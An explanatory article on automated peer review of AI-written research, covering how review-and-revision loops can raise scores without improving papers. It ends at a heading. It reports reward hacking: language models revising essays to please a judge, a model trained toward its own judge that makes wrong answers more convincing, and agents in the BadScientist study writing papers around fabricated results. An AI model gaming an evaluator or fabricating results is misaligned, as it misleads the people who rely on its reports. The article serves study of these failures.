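# Automated peer review of AI-generated research: do review-and-revision loops improve papers or only their scores?

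## What an automated reviewer is and how a review-and-revision loop works

An automated reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a research paper and returns written criticism and, in most cases, a score. Earlier programs could do little more than predict from a paper's features whether a conference would accept it. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the change to around 2023, when models began to take in full manuscripts and produce credible reviews.

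Some of the manuscripts are now AI-generated too, meaning that an AI system wrote the text and usually also produced the idea and experiments. In a review-and-revision loop, one program reviews the paper, another revises it in response, and the new draft goes back for another review. The score often rises from round to round, but it is harder to establish whether the research also improves.

### Peer review at a conference

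Most studies of automated review use machine-learning conferences, partly because data are available. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is the only major conference in the field that releases all its accept and reject decisions, as Yamada, Lange and colleagues note in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). Authors submit a paper without their names on it. Several other researchers review it, each writing a summary and a list of strengths and weaknesses and giving a score, often from 1 to 10. The authors may reply. An area chair, a more senior researcher who handles a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and replies and recommends acceptance or rejection. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, and it accepted 5,355 papers (27.4%).

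Peer review is short of reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It is uncertain how many of the new papers are written by AI. When NeurIPS ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, on the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, 273 scored 100%, which means that Pangram flagged every passage as containing AI text, not that AI wrote every word. Reviewers use AI too. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram classed 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. Conferences have responded differently. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because their authors, as reviewers, had broken rules on language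 models that they had agreed to. AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers an official, labelled AI review, a trial described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). NeurIPS designed a randomised experiment in which some reviewers work with a model and others without. In Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026), the Harvard researchers Gary King and Steven Worthington suggest that some journals could skip routine human reviews. The editor could instead judge from the paper, an AI review made with the journal's official prompt, and the author's response. Authors who could run that prompt themselves would have a strong reason to revise against it before submitting.

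### The parts of an automated reviewer

The simplest automated reviewer is a language model given a paper and asked once to write a review. Biswas and colleagues, like others before them, found that this does not produce good reviews. Most current systems instead divide the work into steps.

A paper arrives as a PDF, which a model may read badly. The AAAI system rescaled the images, converted the file to Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings, tables and formulas) and gave the model both versions. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) has the model read the PDF pages as images. It splits off the appendix for a separate model to summarise, because its developers saw comprehension fall as the input grew longer. Mistakes at this stage carry through to everything after it. Complaints about the AAAI reviews included misread equations and tables.

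Yamada and colleagues prompt their Automated Reviewer to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue, and give it the paper and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. It must fill in a fixed form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations, ethical concerns, separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, and its confidence.

Many systems add a literature search. Without one, a model is limited to its training data, so it may wrongly report that a cited method does not exist or label a familiar idea as new. In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng describe their public web service, often called the Stanford Reviewer. It generates search queries about competing methods, other work on the same problem and related techniques, selects the most relevant preprints, summarises them, and uses the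 summaries to review the paper. *ScholarPeer* (2026) adds a cutoff at the paper's submission date so that the reviewer does not fault the paper for omitting later work.

The AAAI system then made five passes over each paper to assess its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. In the evaluations and correctness passes, the model could run Python to test a formula or code snippet. Afterwards it drafted a review, searched the draft for unsupported claims, and corrected them.

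A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some builders collect several reviews and merge them. Yamada and colleagues generate five reviews independently, then have the model act as area chair and combine them into one verdict. SKEPTHICAL, the system that *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes, collects lists of problems from two different companies' models and has a third company's model merge them. This guards against self-preference, a model's tendency to rate text from itself or similar models above equally good text from others.

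Automated reviewers can produce a score in different ways. Yamada and colleagues ask the model for it directly. Jiang and Ng ask for seven partial marks, d₁ to d₇, and compute the total as b₀ + b₁d₁ + … + b₇d₇, with weights fitted to the human scores of 150 ICLR 2025 submissions. The total therefore approximates what reviewers at one conference tended to reward in one year. The AAAI reviews did not include a score.

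Builders also differ in how they get a model to review. A prompted reviewer is a general-purpose model given good instructions, as in Yamada and colleagues' system. A fine-tuned reviewer has had further training on real reviews. For example, OpenReviewer, which is covered in the survey by Wu and colleagues, is a fairly small Llama model that its developers trained on 79,000 expert reviews. Fine-tuning is meant to fix the bland, over-positive comments that plain prompting tends to produce. A tool-using reviewer can search, run code or call on other models while it works. The categories overlap, since a fine-tuned model can also search the literature. None of these methods guarantees that the criticism is right, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cautions against mistaking prose that reads like a review for reliable validation.

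### The loop, round by round

Call the original draft V₀. A reviewer reads it and returns comments R₀ and a score s₀. A writer, which in these studies is usually another language model, uses the comments to produce V₁, and the cycle repeats. For any round t:

(Rₜ, sₜ) = review(Vₜ)

Vₜ₊₁ = revise(Vₜ, Rₜ)

After T rounds, the score gain is s_T − s₀. The quality gain is the improvement in soundness, evidence, clarity or importance that informed human readers or direct checks would confirm. The formulas don't include the quality gain, so someone has to measure it from outside the loop.

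A revision may change more than the manuscript. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, track the code Cₜ and the experimental results Eₜ alongside the text, and their writer can change all three. A text-only revision leaves C and E unchanged. They also distinguish the guidance Gₜ given to the writer from the review Rₜ. Normally the two are the same, but in one comparison the writer gets the same fixed prompt every round and the reviews are used only for measurement, which isolates what the reviewer's advice contributes. *AutoSupervision* (2026) treats a review as a list of separate concerns, each paired with the author's response, so that a checker can assess whether the revision dealt with each one.

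Vats and colleagues give the writer a memory of every earlier draft, result and comment, but show the reviewer only the current draft so that earlier scores cannot influence new ones. The drawback is that the reviewer cannot tell what the writer has removed since the previous draft.

The guiding reviewer provides the criticism or score that the writer works to satisfy. A held-out reviewer only measures the result, and the writer never sees its output. Vats and colleagues guide the writer with their own reviewer and use the Stanford Reviewer as the held-out one.

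An invented example shows what a loop can do in two rounds. A paper proposes a new way of altering training images and reports that it cuts classification error by two percentage points, based on a single training run on one dataset. The reviewer gives the paper a 4, objecting that one run could be luck, that a standard competing method is missing, and that the abstract claims a general improvement. In the first round, the writer repeats the experiment with five random starting points and adds the missing comparison. The advantage shrinks to 0.6 percentage points but holds up across the runs, and the writer narrows the abstract to match. The reviewer raises the score to 5.5 and asks the writer to explain why the method works and discuss more related research. In the second round, the writer adds a plausible explanation, eight citations and a paragraph on limitations but runs no new experiments,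 and the reviewer raises the score to 6.5.

The score rose from 4 to 5.5 in the first round and to 6.5 in the second, a total gain of 2.5 points. The first round changed what a reader can justifiably believe, since the effect turned out to be smaller than claimed and better supported. The second round may have made the paper easier to publish, but the explanation it added is untested and could be false. This difference between the rounds can't be seen from the scores alone.

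### Three uses of the reviewer

In the invented example, the writer revises the paper in response to the reviewer's comments. How much a revision helps depends on whether the comment was correct and whether the writer was able to do more than change the wording.

A system can also use a reviewer's scores to select among drafts. For example, it might have a writer produce eight versions of a paper and keep the one with the highest score. The reviewer's preferences and the flaws it misses then determine which version the system keeps, even though the writer receives no criticism and may not have been trying to score well.

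Finally, developers can use the score to train the writing model. Wu and colleagues describe CycleResearcher, which writes papers, and CycleReviewer, which was trained to imitate human review scores. Each training pair contains a paper that CycleReviewer scored higher and one it scored lower, and training on these pairs makes CycleResearcher more likely to write like the higher-scoring paper. CycleResearcher retains the reviewer's preferences, including mistaken ones, even if the reviewer is no longer used after training.

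### Where the reviewer sits in an AI scientist

An "AI scientist" is a system that carries a research project from idea to manuscript with little or no human help. The best-known example is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built with academic partners. It starts from a broad topic and proposes research directions, each with a title, a rationale and a plan of experiments. It then searches the literature and discards directions that are too close to existing work. Next, it writes code and runs experiments in four stages: a working prototype, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which matter. The first version ran its experiments in one sequence. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues replaced that sequence with a tree, in which the system tries several variants in parallel and builds on the promising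 ones. When the experiments end, the system fills in a conference template section by section, searches for papers to cite, and revises its own text. A run takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

The Automated Reviewer assesses the finished paper, and in the basic pipeline its review does not go back to the writer for another draft. Other automated evaluators shape the paper earlier. At the end of each stage, a model compares the branches of the tree and picks the experiment from which the next stage will start. Another model, which can interpret images, rejects confusing plots. Yamada and colleagues also used the Automated Reviewer to compare versions of the system. After validating it against past ICLR decisions, they used its scores to argue that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models, although strictly this shows only that the papers score higher.

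### What "quality" can mean

In its explanation of the 2027 submission rules, ICLR divides what reviewers judge into correctness (whether convincing evidence accompanies the main claims) and significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important). The chairs call correctness mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance entirely subjective. Finer divisions are common, and they include soundness (whether the methods and reasoning hold), evidence (whether there is enough of it for the claims), novelty (whether anyone has done the work before), clarity (whether a reader can follow) and later influence (whether other researchers end up using the result).

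A paper can improve on one of these qualities without improving on the others. Good editing makes a flawed experiment easier to read about but doesn't fix the flaw. Vats and colleagues distinguish weaknesses of execution, which more experiments or better code might repair, from weaknesses of the idea. They instruct their writer not to change the paper's central contribution, so it has little room to make a dull idea interesting. Reviewers also judge some of these qualities better than others. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who has run large trials of AI in peer review, says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is strongest at finding inconsistencies that can be checked and weaker at judging novelty and significance.

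There is no agreed ground truth for paper quality against which to test automated reviewers or revision loops. Human scores are the usual substitute, but humans disagree. Jiang and Ng found a rank correlation of only 0.41 between two human reviewers of the same ICLR papers, where 1 would mean they ranked the papers in the same order and 0 would mean their rankings were unrelated. Acceptance depends on the venue's standard and the reviewers assigned, as well as on the paper. Citations take years to accumulate and measure attention, which wrong papers also attract. Direct checks, such as rerunning the code, working through the proof or looking up the cited source, come closest to a fixed standard. However, they take the most work and don't show whether the research question was worth asking.

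## How a score can rise while the paper stays the same

In the invented example, the second round of revision raised the score by a full point without a single new experiment. A small model helps to show where such a point can come from. Suppose an automated reviewer gives a draft V the score

s(V) = q(V) + b(V) + ε

Here q(V) is the draft's quality, meaning the average score that fully informed readers would give it on the same scale. The reviewer's bias, b(V), is everything it consistently adds or subtracts for features that those readers would not count. The noise, ε, averages zero and changes every time the reviewer runs. Subtracting the first score of a loop from the last gives

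s_T − s₀ = (q_T − q₀) + (b_T − b₀) + (ε_T − ε₀)

The score gain is therefore the sum of a quality gain, a gain in whatever the reviewer wrongly rewards, and chance.

If a reviewer scores every draft two points too high, this constant bias cancels when one draft's score is subtracted from another's. Such a reviewer would also still pick the right draft, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The problem is a bias that the writer can influence, such as extra credit for a long bibliography or a confident tone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the rhetoric but not the content shifted AI review scores. A loop yields only the sum of the three terms, so separating them requires further measurements.

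### Four tests

The easiest test is a re-scoring control, in which the reviewer scores the unchanged draft again. Quality and bias are the same both times, so any difference is chance. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71, and an unchanged paper gains a point or more about 8% of the time. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) re-scored 984 unedited papers and found that 27% ended with a higher score and 28% with a lower one. Averaging several scores of each version reduces this noise but not the bias, because a reviewer that overrates long bibliographies does so every time.

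A held-out reviewer tests for biases specific to the guiding reviewer, because the writer has no direct way to exploit the held-out reviewer's own biases. If the guiding score rises by 2 points and the held-out score by 0.5, on comparable scales and with enough runs to make the noise small, about 1.5 points came from biases specific to the guiding reviewer. The other 0.5 could come from a better paper or from biases that automated reviewers share. Adding more automated reviewers can't settle which if they all share those biases. These shared biases may be substantial. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) finds AI reviews far more alike than human ones, both for the same paper and across papers, though it used only one prompt for its AI reviewers and relied on third-party labels to identify real-world AI reviews.

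Blind human readers can expose a bias that automated reviewers share and people don't. Each reader should see only one version of a paper, without knowing whether it is the original. Human readers have their own biases, though, and can also be swayed by polished arguments. Their scores are also noisy, as the rank correlation of 0.41 between ICLR reviewers suggests. If human scores for a version have a standard deviation of one point, a study needs about 63 readings of the originals and 63 of the revisions for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. A ten-reader study that finds no difference therefore doesn't rule out a useful improvement.

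Checks against code and data, such as comparing the paper's tables with the logged results, don't depend on the reader's impression. They cover only part of q, but they can show when a loop is making the paper worse, for instance when a revised abstract reports a significance test that nobody ran.

### Chance that looks like progress

Reviewer noise averages zero across all papers and runs, but it averages above zero among those selected for high scores. Suppose a writer produces five equally good versions of a paper, the reviewer's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the system keeps the version with the highest score. The largest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.163, so the kept version scores on average 0.5 × 1.163 ≈ 0.58 above the mean. Because the five versions are equally good, a fresh score would on average show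 no advantage for the one that was kept.

The average bonus is 0.28 with two versions, 0.77 with ten, and 1.25 with a hundred. For a large number of versions n, it approaches σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so it keeps growing but more and more slowly. A developer who runs a loop for several rounds and reports the best-scoring round gets the same kind of bonus.

The versions will usually differ somewhat in quality. If the standard deviation of their quality is 0.25, the standard deviation of their scores is √(0.25² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.56, and the winner's average lead grows to 0.65. Quality accounts for only 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.5²) = 20% of that lead, so selection improves the paper by an average of 0.13 points.

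Regression to the mean produces a similar illusion when a developer selects papers. Someone who wants to show that a loop works may well start with papers that scored badly, because they have the most room to improve. Some of them scored badly because they are weak and others because the noise went against them, and that bad luck will not usually repeat. Write t = q + b for the part of a score that stays the same on re-scoring, and μ for the average score of all papers. If t and ε are independent and normal, a paper that first scored s has an expected second score of

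E[s′ | s] = μ + ρ(s − μ), where ρ = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(ε))

The expected rise without any edit is (1 − ρ)(μ − s). If μ is 5 and the standard deviation is 1 for t and 0.5 for the noise, then ρ = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and a paper that scored 3 rises on average to 3.4. If the developer selects every paper that scored below 4, the first scores of those papers average 3.39 and their second scores average 3.71. The loop appears to have added 0.32 points, even though no paper was edited. If the noise is as large as the lasting differences between papers, ρ falls to 0.5 and the paper that scored 3 rises on average to 4.

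The developer can correct for this effect by choosing papers with one score and using a fresh score as the baseline, or by re-scoring an unedited control group chosen by the same rule. Re-scoring a random sample of papers would not reveal the effect, because scores that were too high by chance would balance those that were too low.

### Goodhart's law in paper writing

Selecting papers by score can also favor those that benefit from weaknesses in the measure itself. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect, which often occur together.

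In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as with the lucky draft among the five. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Multiplying the winner's lead by 20%, as above, is one such correction.

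The correction depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and finds only a weak effect when the discrepancies are normally distributed. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large discrepancies are common enough that the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A reviewer that is usually off by half a point but occasionally gives a worthless paper a 9 is therefore worse at selecting good papers than its average error suggests.

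Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Among papers written by people, those with more ablations may tend to be better. A writer that adds thirty ablations produces a kind of paper not found among them, and the extra tables may obscure the main result. Similarly, the Stanford Reviewer's fitted weights may not hold for a draft that has been through ten rounds of revision. Even when no writer is optimising against it, a judge can look better on the cases used to tune it than on others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi's account of a production system, describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning and 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

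Causal Goodhart occurs when a writer raises a score by changing something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful researchers tend to run sound experiments and also to write frank limitations sections, so a reviewer trained on real papers may learn to reward those sections. A writer told to add one can then raise the paper's score without improving the experiments.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with a different goal. Conference organizers want sound research, while an author wants acceptance and may keep whichever framing draws the least attention to a failed experiment. Fabricating results is another example. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites the BadScientist study, in which agents wrote papers around invented results and the AI review systems tested accepted up to 82% of them.

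In the score model, regressional Goodhart with pure noise is part of the chance term, and the other mechanisms mostly raise b. None of these mechanisms requires the writing model to understand the reviewer's weakness. Wahi notes that simply keeping high-scoring outputs can come to favor those that exploit it.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Collecting enough human preferences would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold". They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a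 proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. To measure how far either method had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(y) is the probability of answer y after optimisation and π₀(y) its probability before,

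KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), and d = √KL

The gold score then followed these curves closely:

R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d) for best-of-n

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL ln d) for reinforcement learning

R is the average gold score, with the starting model's score set to zero. The coefficient α controls the early gain, and β controls how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both are positive, fitted to the data, and depend on the proxy's size and training. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α_bon / 2β_bon and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α_RL/β_RL − 1). Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, which is overoptimisation in the strict sense.

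For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so its square root, d, is about 0.90 when choosing from 5 answers, 2.43 from 1,000 and 3.16 from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects its curves to the four mechanisms. If the proxy were only the gold score plus independent normal noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score, though the gain would be smaller than the proxy indicated. Such noise therefore can't explain why the gold score fell, and the paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper's formula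 also implies that retraining the proxy on fresh labels between stages softens the downturn but doesn't change the regressional loss. A review loop could do the same by refitting the reviewer to human scores of the revised drafts, but this requires the human readings that most loops are meant to save.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate over-optimization in these methods. Wahi summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward under selection can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to quality.

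Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to the theory. In their model the gain Δ in true reward obeys

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, K is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of all possible answers that suits a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are good. The square root of a logarithm appears for the same reason as in the best-of-five example, since the model comes down to picking the largest of many normal draws.

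Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues used a model in place of people, in this case a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They tested the role of data with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Without label noise, √(ln M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, although plain ln M fitted about as well for their smallest proxy. None of these formulas can be used to predict the round at which a paper-revision loop will become harmful, since rewriting one manuscript in response to comments is a different process from sampling or retraining. They do explain why a small early gain in a good reviewer's scores is no evidence that the tenth round will also help.

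### Essays revised to please a judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of reward hacking in a setting much closer to paper revision. Reward hacking here means that the judge's ratings rise while human readers' ratings stay flat or fall. The study started with 23 college application essays written by people. One instance of a language model, the judge, gave comments and scores from 1 to 10, and a second instance of the same model, the author, rewrote the essay. The cycle ran five times without changing any model weights. Judge and author used the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style.

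The researchers then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays by that rubric. Three people graded each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. As a further check, the researchers used an "offline" judge, the same model with the same instructions but without the earlier drafts in its context. Its judgments did not influence later drafts.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores, which dropped in the last round. The scores from the offline judge, which took no part in the revision, stayed close to the human ones. Using a language model as the judge therefore doesn't explain the gap by itself, and something about taking part in the revision mattered.

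Pan and colleagues varied whether the judge and the author could each see one or three earlier rounds. The gap between the judge's scores and human ratings was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and larger when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues think a shared history leads the two instances to misread the rubric in the same way. This supports the decision by Vats and colleagues to show their reviewer only the current draft, although 23 essays is a small sample for comparing settings. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human ratings of its later drafts went up.

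Conventions was the one rubric item on which human and model scores both kept rising with GPT-3.5. On the other items, human scores levelled off after one revision or declined. Grammar mistakes are easy to identify and can be fixed by rewriting, whereas a request for more depth can lead an author to add sentences that only sound deep.

A sample run in the appendix shows this. The judge's feedback called for deeper reflection on what the experience meant. The author added two general sentences about trust and inspiring others, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned what appears to be the same text, and the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7. The rise looks like bias and the later drops look like noise, though a single run can only illustrate them.

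### What later experiments add

Follow-up work shows that the gap persisted with newer models. In the production system that Wahi describes, an automatic prompt change raised a judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a held-out judge would detect scores rising without any improvement in the work. He had a Qwen3 model solve school mathematics problems and judge its solutions without seeing the answer key, then trained the model towards the solutions it had accepted. He suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so that there would be many wrong answers to study. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy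 stayed near 20%.

The wrong answers had also become more convincing to other judges. A Llama model not used in the training accepted 48% of them before training and 57% after, and a Gemma model went from 76% to 92%. Even a panel that accepted an answer only if judges from all three model families agreed went from 44% to 55%. In the score model, this is a rise in c. The result is worse than the one Pan and colleagues obtained with their offline judge, perhaps because training against a judge finds far more of its weaknesses than five rounds of rewriting do.

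Zhou also found that a judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one on offer, against 71.9% when it had only been told to recompute. Using this kind of judgement as the training reward prevented the inflation. The model's reasoning was suppressed, which limits how far the result applies. When the model could reason normally, it got about 84% of problems right, and the gap between approval and accuracy was under 9 points. A research paper also has no single answer for a reviewer to work out first, but parts of it do, such as a mean that the reviewer can calculate from the data before reading the value in the abstract.

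### When revision should bring real improvement

The theory predicts that a loop will improve the paper when the criticism is correct, someone can check whether the revision has dealt with it, and the writer has the means to fix the fault.

Following a wrong criticism wastes effort or damages the paper, even if the score rises. If nobody can check a fix, describing one may raise the score as much as making it. A writer that can revise only the text cannot supply a missing experiment. It can narrow the claim to fit the evidence, which is a real but modest improvement, but it can also substitute argument for the missing evidence.

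The experiments fit this account. In the essay study, grammar met all three conditions, and human and model scores for it rose together. When training in Zhou's control condition rewarded matching the answer key instead of winning the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the inflation in the judge's scores disappeared. Pan and colleagues note that repeated self-revision works well for programming, where a program's behaviour can serve as a check. For research papers, the obstacle is the effort that checking takes, and *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that AI could reduce it.

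Fixing a real flaw can still lower a paper's score. In the invented example, repeating the experiment shrank the claimed advantage, and a reviewer that favours large effects might have marked the paper down. A loop that keeps a new draft only when its score rises would then discard the more accurate version and return to the draft based on a single lucky run.

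## How closely automated scores match human scores and decisions

How much a review-and-revision loop can achieve depends first on how well the automated reviewer's scores track the quality of papers that haven't been revised to raise those scores. Studies test this by comparing automated scores with human scores and conference decisions, the usual proxies for quality.

Studies use several measures to compare automated scores with human ones, and the same reviewer can do well on one and badly on another. The Pearson correlation describes how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1. The Spearman correlation does the same for rankings. Neither is affected by a constant difference, so a reviewer that gives every paper three points more than people do can still have a correlation of 1. The mean absolute error is the average distance between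 the automated score and the human one, which would be three points for that reviewer. However, when most papers score near the middle, a reviewer can get a low error by giving every paper the average score.

Accept-or-reject decisions need other measures. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, an automated reviewer that rejects everything is right 75% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. Rejecting everything then scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated from scores without an acceptance threshold. It is the probability that a random accepted paper has a higher score than a random rejected one, counting ties as half.

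### How far human reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first of these experiments as programme chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. The first committee accepted 43 papers, and the second accepted 22 of those.

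The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when the second experiment took place. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, 50.6% were rejected by the other, while 14.9% of rejected papers would have been accepted on a second review. Agreement was lowest on the papers chosen for talks and spotlights. If the conference had accepted only those papers, the other committee would have rejected 88.8% of them. The overall disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if cases that the area chairs had marked as borderline are counted as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

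Individual reviewers agree with each other less than committees do, because a committee pools several opinions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* gives a correlation of 0.18 over 112,180 pairs of reviews of the same ICLR 2026 paper. The number of pairs implies that they include reviews Pangram labelled as AI-generated, so the figure is not purely human. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) finds a similar correlation of 0.16 at CCN 2023, a computational neuroscience conference. Correcting for some reviewers being harsher than others raised it only to just under 0.19. At ICLR 2023, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.49 with reviewers' stated confidence, but only 10% of reviewers claimed the highest level.

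Reviewers' scores can be close together despite these low correlations. In *DeepInstructor* (2026), the Spearman correlation over 112,001 pairs of reviewers is again 0.18, yet 80% of the pairs differ by at most two points. (The number of pairs is so close to the ICLR 2026 count that both may describe the same reviews.) The paper concludes that the correlation understates how far reviewers agree. But when scores bunch together, two reviewers who had read different papers would also often score within two points of each other, and the correlation is low because it doesn't count that as agreement.

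### The ceiling this sets

An automated reviewer can't match human scores better than their noise allows, and it is possible to work out roughly where the limit lies. Suppose that each review score is the sum of a part that all reviewers of the paper share and a part peculiar to one reviewer. The correlation r between two reviewers is then the shared part's proportion of the variance. Averaging k reviews leaves the shared part as it is and shrinks the rest. The reliability of the average, meaning its expected correlation with the average of k fresh reviewers, is

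R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.18 and four reviewers, R = 0.72 / 1.54 ≈ 0.47. A perfect predictor would know the shared part exactly and the personal parts not at all, so its correlation with the average of four reviews would be √0.47 ≈ 0.68. Against one reviewer's score it could manage only √0.18 ≈ 0.42.

By the same reasoning, a fifth human reviewer's scores would correlate with the average of the other four at 0.18 × √(4 / 1.54) ≈ 0.29. An automated reviewer that reached 0.29 against the same average would therefore do as well as a typical single human reviewer, even though 0.29 looks low on its own.

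These limits depend on r. With Jiang and Ng's rank correlation of 0.41 between reviewers at ICLR 2025, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 0.86 and a human benchmark of about 0.55. Timing may explain part of the difference between the two years, because the ICLR 2026 scores date from before the authors' replies, and reviewers' scores tend to converge in the discussion that follows. Convergence doesn't necessarily make the scores more reliable. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores only from 0.575 to 0.586. If discussion brings reviewers closer to each other but not to a second committee, agreement within one committee overstates the ceiling.

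There is a hint of this in the 2014 data too. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 scores and found that, after allowing for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation came from the paper and half from the individual reviewer's opinion. They regard this split as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But their model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviews and about 0.75 between averages of three, so the committees agreed less than the model predicts.

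A predictor can exceed the limit if it has information about the individual reviewers' opinions, for example because its training data included the reviews. A correlation well above the limit is therefore a reason to check for data leakage.

A reviewer at the ceiling would not necessarily be a good judge of research. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree with each other but be wrong. They also checked citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. They acknowledge that citations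 are a flawed measure of quality. Still, an automated reviewer that imitated conference scores perfectly would also miss any aspects of quality that those scores miss.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer against conference decisions

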